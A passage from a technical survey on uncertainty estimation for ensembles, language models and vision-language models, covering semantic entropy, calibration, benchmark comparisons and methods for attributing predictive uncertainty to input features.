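With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and 0.693 nats when two classes are equally likely. For an ensemble of $M$ members with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average prediction $\bar{p}$, the total entropy has two parts:

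$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The expected entropy is the members' average uncertainty. The mutual information $I$ measures their disagreement and is zero when they all make the same prediction.

Suppose one member of an ensemble predicts (0.9, 0.1) for "horse" and "cow" and another predicts (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), with a total entropy of 0.693. Each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the other 0.368 comes from disagreement between them. If both members predict (0.5, 0.5), the total is again 0.693, but none of it comes from disagreement.

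Researchers commonly treat the expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. If ensemble members trained on the same data disagree, that data is not enough to determine the prediction, and more data should reduce the disagreement. If they all assign every outcome the same probability, more data seems unlikely to help.

Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because it depends on the model class and the features. Suppose two breeds of horse differ only in colour and the pictures are black and white. Every member of an ensemble would give each breed a probability of one half, so the uncertainty would appear aleatoric, even though colour pictures would remove it.

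Members can also agree because they lack the same knowledge. Networks trained only on horses and cows might all predict (0.5, 0.5) for a sharp photograph of a camel. The split would then count all the uncertainty as aleatoric, although training on camels would remove it.

The amount of disagreement also depends on how one builds the ensemble. A higher dropout rate usually makes the predictions vary more, even with the same training data. Mutual information also does not detect a shortcut that all the members share. It is safer to treat the two parts only as the average uncertainty of the members and the disagreement between them.

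### The likelihood of a generated answer

Training several large language models for an ensemble usually takes too much compute. Training several small sets of additional weights for one shared model takes less, as *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang et al., 2026) describes. But most methods for estimating uncertainty in generated text use a single model with fixed weights.

The simplest measure is the likelihood of the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. Long answers get low likelihoods because each token's probability is below 1. An answer of twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has a likelihood of 0.36, the same as an answer of two tokens with a probability of 0.6 each.

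Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens removes this bias, but it can hide a single doubtful word. If an answer has nineteen tokens with a probability of 0.99 and a date with a probability of 0.2, the average corresponds to 0.91 per token, which gives little sign that the date is doubtful. An alternative is to compute the entropy of the model's distribution at each token and take the maximum.

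A model also divides the probability of one answer among its different wordings, so the likelihood of a single wording can understate the model's confidence in the answer. If a model is certain that the capital of Australia is Canberra, it may still give "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" a probability of one half each, although it is uncertain only about the wording.

### Semantic entropy and other measures of agreement

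Semantic entropy avoids this problem by measuring uncertainty about meanings. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt, often ten, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, according to a separate language model. "The meeting is in Canberra" entails "The meeting is in Australia", but not the other way round, so these two answers belong to different clusters.
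3. Estimate the probability of each cluster and compute the entropy of these probabilities.

If seven answers say "Canberra", two say "Sydney" and one says "Melbourne", the entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten different meanings would give 2.30.

This example uses the number of answers in each cluster. Another version adds up the likelihoods of the answers, which requires access to the model's probabilities. The choice seems to matter little. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports AUROCs for both versions with Falcon-7B-Instruct, an older model, and they differ by at most 0.013 on each of five question sets.

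McCabe and Huang (2026) explain in *SENECA* that entropy computed from ten samples tends to be too low because it leaves out answers that the model could give but didn't. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The true entropy is 0.325, but there is a 35% chance that all ten samples are the same, which makes the estimate 0.

Answers whose meaning appears only once help correct for this. In the example with clusters of 7, 2 and 1, one of the ten samples has a meaning that no other sample shares, which suggests about a 10% chance that the next sample will have a new meaning. A standard correction based on this estimate raises the entropy from 0.80 to 1.00. McCabe and Huang developed their own correction for small samples, and a variant of it had the third-highest overall AUROC in their comparison of methods for detecting wrong answers.

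Clustering also discards the degree to which answers entail one another. A measure called Deg instead uses the average dissimilarity between sampled answers. If answers in the same cluster count as identical and answers in different clusters as completely different, the clusters of 7, 2 and 1 give $1 - (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46$. A related measure, EigV, estimates the number of distinct meanings from eigenvalues, much as SpRAy estimates the number of groups of heatmaps, and would give 3 here. Kernel Language Entropy (KLE) computes an entropy from a graph of how strongly the answers entail one another.

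All these measures combine different reasons why answers disagree. For example, answers may vary because the question is unclear, even if the model has the knowledge it needs.

### Probes and stated confidence

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times the computation of sampling one. A probe, which is a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether an answer is wrong, adds little computation. But it requires access to the activations, and training it requires answers labeled right or wrong. Training a probe to predict semantic entropy instead removes the need for these labels, but the probe then learns to assign low uncertainty to wrong answers that have low semantic entropy.

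One can also ask a model how confident it is. The prompt can ask for a number, or it can allow the model to write "UNKNOWN" instead of an answer. A third method, P(True), is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "True" as the confidence score. This requires one more run and access to the output probabilities.

When a model is asked to state its confidence as a number, the number is often uninformative. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) asked twelve vision-language models for such a number. They could not extract one from 9.6% of the responses, and 80.7% of the remaining responses stated the maximum confidence. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.71 for P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" when judging its own answer.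 Both methods rely on the model's assessment of itself, but P(True) can distinguish between two answers that the model would call true, because the probability of "True" may be 0.99 for one and 0.7 for the other.

### Ranking and calibration

AUROC measures only how well an estimate ranks the answers. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ answers into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and averages the differences:

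$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. Suppose 60 answers have an average confidence of 0.9 and 75% of them are right, while 40 answers have an average confidence of 0.6 and 65% are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

A model can rank its right answers above its wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose half its answers are right, and it gives a confidence of 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one. The AUROC is 1, but the average confidence is 0.985 and the accuracy is 0.5, so the calibration error is about 0.49. If the model instead gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, the calibration error is 0, but the AUROC drops to 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same confidence.

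Labelled examples are enough to fix the first model, because one can use them to learn a function that converts 0.99 to nearly 1 and 0.98 to nearly 0. No function of the confidence can help the second model, because all its answers have the same confidence. Rescaling usually keeps the order of the confidence values, so it can improve calibration without improving the detection of errors.

Real models' uncertainty scores can also rank answers well but be poorly calibrated. On trivia questions, Ou and colleagues found that P(True) had the highest AUROC of sixteen methods on Qwen3-4B, at 0.86, but a calibration error of 0.53. Ecc, a measure of agreement between samples, had a calibration error of only 0.22, but its AUROC of 0.34 was worse than chance. A user needs good ranking to send the most doubtful tenth of answers to a person for checking, and also needs good calibration to weigh a 5% chance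 of error against its consequences.

### When likelihood does as well as semantic entropy

Ou and colleagues tested the sixteen methods on two Qwen3 models, two Llama 3.2 models and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The models had to answer trivia questions from TriviaQA, school mathematics problems from GSM8K and short programming problems from HumanEval without writing out any reasoning. The table shows the AUROC of five methods on TriviaQA for the four smaller models. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

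| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the answer | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Deg | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

On Qwen3-1.7B, likelihood did about as well as semantic entropy, and on Qwen3-4B it did clearly better with a fraction of the computation. On the Llama models, semantic entropy did much better. P(True) was the best method on Qwen3-4B but performed at chance level on the Llama models, so its success on one model does not reliably predict its success on another.

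Length bias may explain part of the difference. On Llama-3.2-3B, likelihood had a calibration error of 0.518 and an identical Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one). The two measures coincide if nearly all the likelihoods are close to zero and about 52% of the answers are right. Likelihoods that low suggest long answers. But averaging over the tokens raised the AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.61, so length can't explain the whole difference.

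Semantic entropy had no clear advantage over likelihood on mathematics or programming. On GSM8K, AUROC ranged across models from 0.47 to 0.62 for likelihood and from 0.46 to 0.60 for semantic entropy. These figures have standard errors of several points because the models solved very few of the problems without writing out the steps. On HumanEval, both methods were close to chance for the two Qwen3 models. For Llama-3.2-1B, likelihood reached 0.59 and semantic entropy 0.52. The entailment model was trained on ordinary sentences, so it probably can't detect whether two different programs do the same thing.

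Deg and EigV had the best average rank across the benchmark's seven measures, followed by the likelihood of the answer. Likelihood is therefore a good baseline to include whenever the model's probabilities are available. But the averages cover only the four small models, and the methods ranked differently on Qwen3 and Llama.

Semantic entropy can also fail on ordinary text. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.59 for semantic entropy on four tasks with Llama-2-13B-Chat, an older model. Anyone who plans to rely on one of these methods should therefore test it on their model and task first.

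### Vision-language models

Seifi and colleagues compared uncertainty estimates on twelve vision-language models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL series, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used five benchmarks of questions about images and grouped the results by the length of the expected answer. The table gives the average AUROC over the twelve models.

| Method | Runs of the model | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
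|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| P(True) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| KLE, 10 samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

For short answers, token entropy did nearly as well as KLE while using two runs instead of eleven. In a long answer, the entropy of a single token is much less related to whether the whole answer is right, and token entropy did only slightly better than chance.

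The models generated their answers at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the output more predictable but removes most of the information in the entropy. If two tokens have logits that differ by 2, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the difference becomes 20, and the less likely token has a probability of about two in a billion. Seifi and colleagues therefore ran each model a second time at a temperature of 1 just to measure its uncertainty.

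Semantic entropy is less useful for short answers because the samples are often identical. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, ten samples formed only 1.4 and 2.3 clusters on average, compared with more than five for free-form answers. Many questions therefore have an entropy of zero, so the method can't rank them against each other.

Of the leading methods, only P(True) improved with model size. Its average AUROC rose from 0.66 for the 2-billion-parameter models to 0.75 for those with at least 26 billion, while KLE's stayed about the same. For long answers from the largest models, P(True) reached 0.76 and KLE 0.72, so KLE's extra samples brought no benefit there.

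Seifi and colleagues then combined the methods, using token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(True) for longer ones. They also flagged every question for which the model wrote "UNKNOWN" when the prompt allowed it. With three runs per question, the combination's average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.74 for KLE. They designed the combination after seeing how the methods performed on the same benchmarks, so its advantage may be smaller on other benchmarks.

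Even so, none of the methods came close to perfect ranking. Suppose a user accepts an error rate of 20% among the answered questions. With perfect ranking, a model that is right on 62 of 100 questions could answer 77 or 78 of them, because it could give all 62 right answers and add wrong ones until they made up a fifth of the total. For short answers, the best method let the model answer 51% of the questions. For long answers, it let the model answer 36%, compared with 70% under perfect ranking.

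Even after the researchers rescaled each method with labelled examples, its calibration error was between 0.11 and 0.13, no better than giving every answer the same probability of error. They attribute this to wrong answers that the models gave with high confidence.

### Errors that a model repeats

Sampling methods treat agreement between answers as a sign that they are right, so they assign low uncertainty to a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Karimi and colleagues call this the "wrong-consensus trap". In their invented example, a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" nine times and "Canberra" once. The semantic entropy is 0.325 nats, compared with 0.80 in the earlier example, where "Canberra" was the most common answer.

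Karimi and colleagues propose an adjustment. They compute a similar entropy from embeddings of the answers and divide it by its maximum to get a score $u$ between 0 and 1. They then increase the score if the largest cluster looks unreliable, for example because its answers differ a lot from one another. The adjusted score is

$$\hat{u} = \frac{\lambda u}{1 + (\lambda - 1)u}$$

where $\lambda$ is at least 1 and grows with the signs of unreliability. In the Sydney example, the score rises from 0.55 to 0.62. The threshold for declining to answer is 0.58, so the model no longer returns "Sydney".

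But if all ten answers are "Sydney", there is only one cluster and $u$ is 0. The formula then gives 0 for every value of $\lambda$, so the adjustment can't detect a unanimous error. The adjustment works in the invented example only because one of the samples was "Canberra".

Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem either. If a model answers "Sydney" 99% of the time, a thousand samples only give a more precise estimate of a low entropy. Sampling varies which tokens the model picks but doesn't change the weights that make "Sydney" likely. Seifi and colleagues also tested methods that alter the image and the question between samples, and found no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling.

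Vision-language models make such errors too. In *Why Context Matters in VQA & Reasoning*, Amara, Klein and colleagues (2024) measured semantic entropy from ten samples on 100 yes-or-no questions that a model could answer only by looking at the picture. They found that PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model, was more prone to confident errors than several LLaVA models, and called these errors "silent failures" because low entropy gives no warning of them. These models are now old, but the newer models that Seifi and colleagues tested make the same kind of confident error.

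Other estimates from the same model often fail on the same questions. A model that nearly always answers "Sydney" also gives that answer a high likelihood, and may well judge it true when asked. Conformal prediction can limit how often such errors occur but can't identify them. Karimi and colleagues use it to set the threshold for declining to answer, so that the error rate among accepted answers stays below a chosen limit. With a limit of 10%, up to one accepted answer in ten could still be a confident error.

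Detecting an error that a model repeats requires information beyond the model's own answers, such as a reliable document or labelled errors for training a probe. A second model can also help, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

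## Which input features make a classifier uncertain

The amount of disagreement in an ensemble doesn't show which part of the input causes it. The simplest way to find out is to apply an ordinary attribution method to the uncertainty. But an ensemble's uncertainty consists of products of its members' outputs, and it is more natural to attribute these products to pairs of features than to single features.

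### The covariance of the members' attributions

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, measure uncertainty by the variance of the outputs $y_1, \dots, y_M$ of $M$ networks around their average $\bar y$. Multiplying out the squares gives a weighted sum of products:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (y_m - \bar y)^2 = \sum_{m,m'} b_{mm'}\,y_m y_{m'}$$

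The weight $b_{mm'}$ is $1/M - 1/M^2$ when $m$ and $m'$ are the same network and $-1/M^2$ otherwise. Suppose an attribution method gives feature $i$ the score $R_{mi}$ for network $m$, and each network's scores add up to its output. Then every product splits into pairs of features:

$$y_m y_{m'} = \sum_{i,j} R_{mi}\,R_{m'j}$$

BiLRP splits the similarity of two pictures in the same way. Adding up the pairs with the weights $b_{mm'}$ gives the covariance of the attributions:

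$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (R_{mi} - \bar R_i)(R_{mj} - \bar R_j)$$

The whole method is to compute an ordinary attribution for each member and then take the covariance. The entries of $C$ add up to $s^2$.

Two linear ensemble members with weights (1, 2) and (1, −2) give outputs of 3 and −1 on the input (1, 1), with an average of 1 and a variance of 4. Their attributions equal their weights, so the average attribution is (1, 0), which assigns the average prediction entirely to the first feature. But both members give that feature the same attribution, so all the variance comes from the second. If the first feature were the horse watermark, it would determine the average prediction and contribute nothing to the uncertainty.

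The table adds two other ensembles with the same input.

| Weights of the two members | Outputs | Variance | $C_{11}$ | $C_{22}$ | $C_{12}$ and $C_{21}$, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (1, −2) | 3 and −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| (2, 1) and (0, −1) | 3 and −1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, −1) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In the second ensemble, half the variance comes from the interaction, because the member that scores one feature higher also scores the other higher. In the third, the members differ on both features, but the differences cancel out.

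A heatmap needs one score per feature, and Bley and colleagues offer two ways to compute it. The diagonal version keeps only $C_{ii}$. The marginal version also adds half of every interaction the feature takes part in, so the score equals the covariance between the feature's attribution and the total output. Only the marginal scores add up to the variance of the total output. In the third ensemble, the diagonal version gives each feature a score of 1 although there is no uncertainty to explain, while the marginal version gives 0.

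The method shares the limitations of the attribution method it uses. With linear members, $C_{ij}$ is the covariance of the weights times $x_i x_j$, so a feature with the value zero can't contribute to uncertainty, just as gradient times input assigns zero attribution to a black pixel.

### When the variance of explanations explains the variance

The diagonal entries of $C$ are the variances of the attribution scores, which could also serve as error bars on the explanation. Schiller and colleagues point out that these variances explain the predictive variance only if the attribution method is linear in the prediction and its scores add up to the output. They say that LRP and Integrated Gradients meet these conditions, while LIME and sampled versions of SHAP do not.

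Sampling noise is the main difficulty. Suppose both ensemble members are the same network, with an output of 3 and an exact attribution of (1, 2), but separate sampling runs estimate the attribution as (1.2, 1.8) and (0.8, 2.2). The ensemble's output has no variance, yet the diagonal version assigns 0.04 to each feature. For Shapley values, using the same sampled feature orders for every member would at least give identical members identical attributions.

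Even with deterministic attribution methods, the entries of $C$ may not add up to the ensemble's variance. Integrated Gradients scores add up to the output minus the baseline output, so the entries of $C$ add up to the variance of that difference. This matches the ensemble's variance if all members give the same output for the baseline, but otherwise it may not. AttnLRP lets biases absorb part of the relevance, so in a transformer the entries of $C$ usually would not add up to the ensemble's variance.

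### Removing the features that cause disagreement

Bley and colleagues tested their method on seven tabular regression datasets, including house prices, wine quality and electricity prices. For each dataset, they trained ten networks with three hidden layers of 900, 600 and 300 neurons. They then ran a deletion test on the 100 test inputs with the highest variance. In this test, they tracked the variance as they replaced features with values drawn conditionally on the remaining features.

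The table shows the area under the variance curve, averaged over the datasets. Lower values are better. The second column shows results from the same test with ten dropout versions of a single network.

| Method | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of LRP, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| Covariance of LRP, marginal | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| LRP applied to the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
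| Covariance of gradient times input, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| Covariance of gradient times input, marginal | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| Gradient times input applied to the variance | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| Integrated Gradients applied to the variance | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Sampled Shapley values of the variance | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Gradient of the variance | 0.482 | 0.510 |

The diagonal version with LRP was best or tied for best on six of the seven datasets with each kind of ensemble. But the marginal versions did about as well as applying the same attribution method directly to the variance, so most of the gain came from leaving out the interactions. The similar performance is unsurprising for gradient times input, because when the ensemble members are linear and have no constant terms, the direct scores are twice the marginal ones and rank the features identically.

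That seems odd, since the interactions are part of the variance. Bley and colleagues suggest that the interactions hold only near the original input and become unreliable as the test replaces more features. A user who wants to know the effect of changing one feature might still need them.

The interactions were useful in another of their examples, an ensemble of ten convolutional networks that predicted German electricity prices. Around midnight during a storm in February 2020, the attribution showed strong interactions between high renewable production and low demand. This suggested that the uncertainty depended on the difference between the two, which is the demand left for other power stations. Over the whole month, the ensemble was more uncertain when this difference was small.

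### Finding what the training data lacked

The test closest to a real vision problem used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Bley and colleagues removed every picture with eyeglasses from the training data, then trained an ensemble of five VGG-16 networks, an older convolutional design, to classify faces as male or female. They then trained a copy of the ensemble further on the removed pictures, and repeated the experiment with hats.

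The diagonal heatmaps of the first ensemble highlighted the glasses or the hat as a main source of uncertainty, and the extra training greatly reduced the scores for these features. Accuracy rose from 97.9% to 98.2% for glasses and from 98.0% to 98.3% for hats.

This is promising because an engineer could use such a heatmap to decide which pictures to collect. Unlike the hospital tag, which was absent from the analysed X-rays, the glasses are visible in the pictures that make the ensemble uncertain, so the engineer doesn't have to guess what the training data lacks. However, the researchers analysed the 100 pictures whose uncertainty fell most after the extra training, which favours pictures where the glasses or hat mattered. They also knew what they had removed, and the gain in accuracy came from the added pictures, so it doesn't measure how much the heatmaps would help someone who didn't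 know.

### Changing the input until the model is surer

CLUE, by Antorán and colleagues, searches for a similar input on which the model is more certain. For a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9, the similar input might be the same digit with the loop clearly closed. The attribution is the absolute difference between the two inputs.

A search over raw pixels could easily end at meaningless noise that makes the model confident. CLUE therefore searches only the inputs that a generative model can produce. This requires training the generative model once and running an optimisation for every explanation. Bley and colleagues warn that the generator's own biases can affect the result. For instance, a generator trained on faces without glasses might remove glasses from an image only because it can't generate them.

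*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) uses uncertainty to improve ordinary counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to get a different prediction. A useful counterfactual should be realistic and clearly belong to the new class. An input unlike the training data tends to have high epistemic uncertainty, and one in a region where the classes overlap has high aleatoric uncertainty, so choosing counterfactuals with low uncertainty favours both properties. In the paper's tests, all on tabular data, this approach was competitive with more elaborate methods.

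### Shapley values of entropy

Watson and colleagues keep the Shapley formula and change its target to the entropy of the predicted distribution. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, write the value of a set of features $S$ as

$$v(S, x) = \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S}}\big[H(Y \mid X = (x_S, X_{\bar S}))\big]$$

The features in $S$ keep their values from the input $x$, the others take values drawn from the data, and $v$ is the average entropy of the resulting predictions. The scores add up to the entropy of the prediction for $x$ minus the average entropy over the data. A positive score means the feature makes the prediction more uncertain than usual.

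Attributing uncertainty can give very different results from attributing the prediction, as the toy sentiment model shows. Its logistic version has an entropy of 0.69 nats for the empty phrase, 0.37 for "good", 0.66 for "not" and 0.48 for "not good". If the four phrases are equally common, the average entropy is 0.55, and the Shapley values for "not good" are −0.11 for "good" and 0.04 for "not". For the sentiment score, the Shapley values on the same data are −0.125 for "good" and −1.375 for "not". "Not" accounts for nearly all of the negative score but slightly raises the uncertainty, while "good" lowers it.

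Inputs mixed in this way may never occur in reality. This is a greater problem when explaining uncertainty than when explaining predictions, because an unfamiliar input can itself make a model uncertain. The alternative is to predict from the features in $S$ alone, but this requires a separate predictive distribution for every subset, which Watson and colleagues consider intractable. For regression, their method InfoSHAP fits a second model to the size of the first model's errors and explains the second model, so the quality of the scores depends on how well the second model fits those errors.

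Koenen and colleagues extend the approach to predictions with several parts, such as a forecast for the next two days. Suppose each day is equally likely to be warm or cold, and one feature determines whether the two days always match or are independent. The entropy for each day is 0.69 nats either way, so attributing each day's entropy separately gives this feature a score of zero. But the joint entropy is 0.69 when the days match and 1.39 when they are independent, so attributing the joint entropy detects the feature's effect. Attributing the entropy of the second day given the first, which is 0 when the days match and 0.69 when they are independent, also detects the effect but assigns all of it to the second day.

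### Attributing a variance that the model predicts

Instead of comparing several networks, one can train a single network to predict how noisy its target is. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues, in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, add a second output to a regression network, so that it returns a mean $\hat\mu$ and a variance $\hat\sigma^2$ for each input. They first train the mean on its own and then minimise

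$$\sum_i \left(\log \hat\sigma_i^2 + \frac{(y_i - \hat\mu_i)^2}{\hat\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

The first term penalises large variances and the second penalises variances too small for the errors. If the squared error for some kind of input averages 4, the loss is lowest at a predicted variance of 4. Any attribution method can then take $\hat\sigma^2$ as its target. The extra output adds only one column of weights to the last layer, so one can add it to an already trained network.

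Iversen and colleagues compared Shapley values of the predicted variance with CLUE and InfoSHAP on artificial data, in which five of 75 features controlled the noise and the rest controlled the mean. For each input, they counted how many of the five noise features were among the five highest-scoring features. With the simpler type of noise, Shapley values found 85% of them, InfoSHAP found 59%, and CLUE found 7%, the same as random guessing. However, CLUE ranked most of the noise features at the top on average over the 200 most uncertain inputs, so it seems to need an input with a lot of uncertainty to remove.

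They also ran a test on images made by placing two handwritten digits on one canvas. The white digit set the mean of the target, and the grey one set its standard deviation. LRP assigned 94% of the relevance for the predicted variance to the grey digit, while Integrated Gradients assigned 38%. The network had a separate branch for the variance, which may have made the task easier than in an ordinary classifier.

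Results on real data were less clear. The researchers added noise to the three features that each method scored highest on average, then checked whether this weakened the correlation between the predicted variance and the size of the errors. On a dataset about controlling an aircraft, the correlation fell by 0.17 for Shapley values of the predicted variance, 0.10 for InfoSHAP and 0.03 for CLUE. On a dataset of 1,599 red wines, the noise had no noticeable effect for any method.

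A predicted variance covers only aleatoric uncertainty. A network trained on horses and cows has no examples that would teach it to predict a large variance for camels, so attributing the variance can't replace an attribution based on disagreement. The experiments also cover only regression. For classifiers, Iversen and colleagues suggest using the entropy of the predicted probabilities or working with the logits.

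### Attributing the width of a conformal interval

For a numerical target, conformal prediction returns an interval instead of a set of classes, and a wider interval means more uncertainty. In *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025) use Shapley values to attribute this width to the input features. For each subset of the features, they train a model on those features alone, calibrate it and record the width of its interval for the input.

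Suppose the interval is 10 units wide with no features, 6 with only feature A, 9 with only feature B, and 4 with both. The Shapley values are −4.5 for A and −1.5 for B, so A narrows the interval three times as much as B.

The simplest conformal intervals have the same width for every input, so their attributions are the same for every input. Explaining a particular prediction requires a version that adapts the width to each input, for example by also predicting the size of the error.

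Twelve features require 4,096 models. Sampling feature orders reduces this to at most the number of orders times the number of features, but for a dataset with 238 features, even 50 orders could require 11,900 models. Like ROAR, the method retrains the model every time the features change, so its scores don't describe how one trained network uses the features. The repeated training rules the method out for large networks, and the experiments used linear models, random forests and boosted trees.

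The interval width also reflects both the features that control the mean and those that control the noise. In an artificial dataset where five features controlled the mean and five others controlled the noise, the importance scores for the width fell between those for the mean and those for the variance. This makes sense because a model that lacks a feature needed to predict the mean makes larger errors and so needs wider intervals, even if that feature doesn't affect the noise.

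### Using attributions to estimate the uncertainty

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, reverse the order and use an attribution to build the uncertainty estimate. They train a decoder to reconstruct a classifier's input from its internal representation. If the decoder reconstructs an input poorly, the input is probably unlike the training data. Their estimate, egRUE, weights the reconstruction error of each feature by how much the classifier relies on it:

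$$\sigma_e(x) = \sum_j |x_j - \hat x_j|\,\omega_j, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_k |\phi_k|}$$

Here $\hat x_j$ is the reconstructed value and $\phi_j$ is the feature's attribution from a version of Expected Gradients. Each term of the sum is one feature's share of the uncertainty. If two features have errors of 0.5 and 0.1 and weights of 0.1 and 0.9, their shares are 0.05 and 0.09, so the feature with the smaller error contributes more.

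In one case, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man, with an uncertainty of 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the feature "smoker". An oncologist commented that a yes-or-no answer was not enough and that one had to know how much the man smoked. This is sensible, but the feature's score means only that the classifier relied on the feature and the decoder reconstructed it poorly.

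Wang and colleagues tested egRUE on retinal scans, pictures of blood cells and two sets of cancer records. Its AUROC for detecting wrong predictions on the retinal scans was 0.786, compared with 0.757 for a deep ensemble. On the lung cancer records it was 0.835, compared with 0.814 for simple entropy, but that result varied by about 0.1. Removing the weights lowered the correlation between the estimate and the classifier's loss from 0.69 to 0.59 on the lung cancer records and from 0.44 to 0.40 on the retinal scans.

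The weights could make egRUE underestimate uncertainty if the classifier relies on a shortcut. In a picture of a camel with the horse watermark, the animal's pixels would get almost no weight if the classifier used only the watermark. The decoder might fail completely to reconstruct the camel, but egRUE would discount this error and its uncertainty estimate would be low.

### Comparing uncertainty attributions

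Uncertainty attributions are hard to compare because researchers have tested them in different ways. Schiller and colleagues therefore applied eight metrics to the diagonal version of the covariance method. They combined it with several attribution methods and two ways of creating an ensemble from one network: Monte Carlo dropout and dropconnect, which switches off individual weights instead of neurons. They used a dataset of wines with 11 measured properties and the handwritten digits of MNIST.

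Some metrics, such as the removal test, carry over from ordinary attribution. The new idea is "conveyance", or whether added uncertainty reaches the scores of the right features. One test moves a feature four standard deviations above its average and checks whether the feature rises in the ranking. A rise from sixth to second place scores (6 − 2)/6, or 0.67. Another test compares the scores with a mathematical approximation of how the random switching should affect them. The table gives five of the eight metrics for the wine data with dropout.

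| Metric | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Gradient times input | Sampled SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ranking with a new random seed (higher is better) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Rise of the altered feature (higher is better) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.50 | −2.01 |
| Rank agreement with the approximation (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Removal test (lower is better) | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
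| Sensitivity to small changes in the input (lower is better) | 24.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 510.4 |

The gradient methods and LRP were far ahead on consistency and conveyance. Sampled SHAP did best on sensitivity, even though a new random seed changed its ranking almost completely. This may be because its scores were almost uniform, and a nearly uniform list changes little in relative terms when the input changes. SHAP scored 2.38 out of a possible 2.40 on another metric, which measures how evenly the scores are spread over the features, probably because sampling noise outweighed the real disagreement.

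These results don't show that Shapley values are unsuitable for explaining uncertainty. Schiller and colleagues included sampled SHAP and LIME, which violate the covariance method's assumptions, to test whether the metrics would detect this. Iversen and colleagues applied Shapley values directly to a predicted variance, which doesn't require those assumptions, and Shapley values performed best on most of the tabular data.

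On MNIST, by contrast, all the methods gave nearly the same ranking with every seed, but inverting the colours of small patches lowered their ranking on average. It is unclear whether the attributions were wrong or whether inverting a patch is a poor way to add uncertainty to an image. The removal test has a similar weakness, because removing features is supposed to lower uncertainty but can raise it by making the input unfamiliar.

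The metrics also agreed poorly, so a good result on one is weak evidence of overall quality. The two kinds of conveyance test were almost uncorrelated on the wine data (coefficients between −0.11 and 0.09). For most metrics, when one attribution method scored well on an input, another did not reliably do so. The removal test was consistent across methods on the wine data (correlation 0.82) but not on MNIST (0.04).

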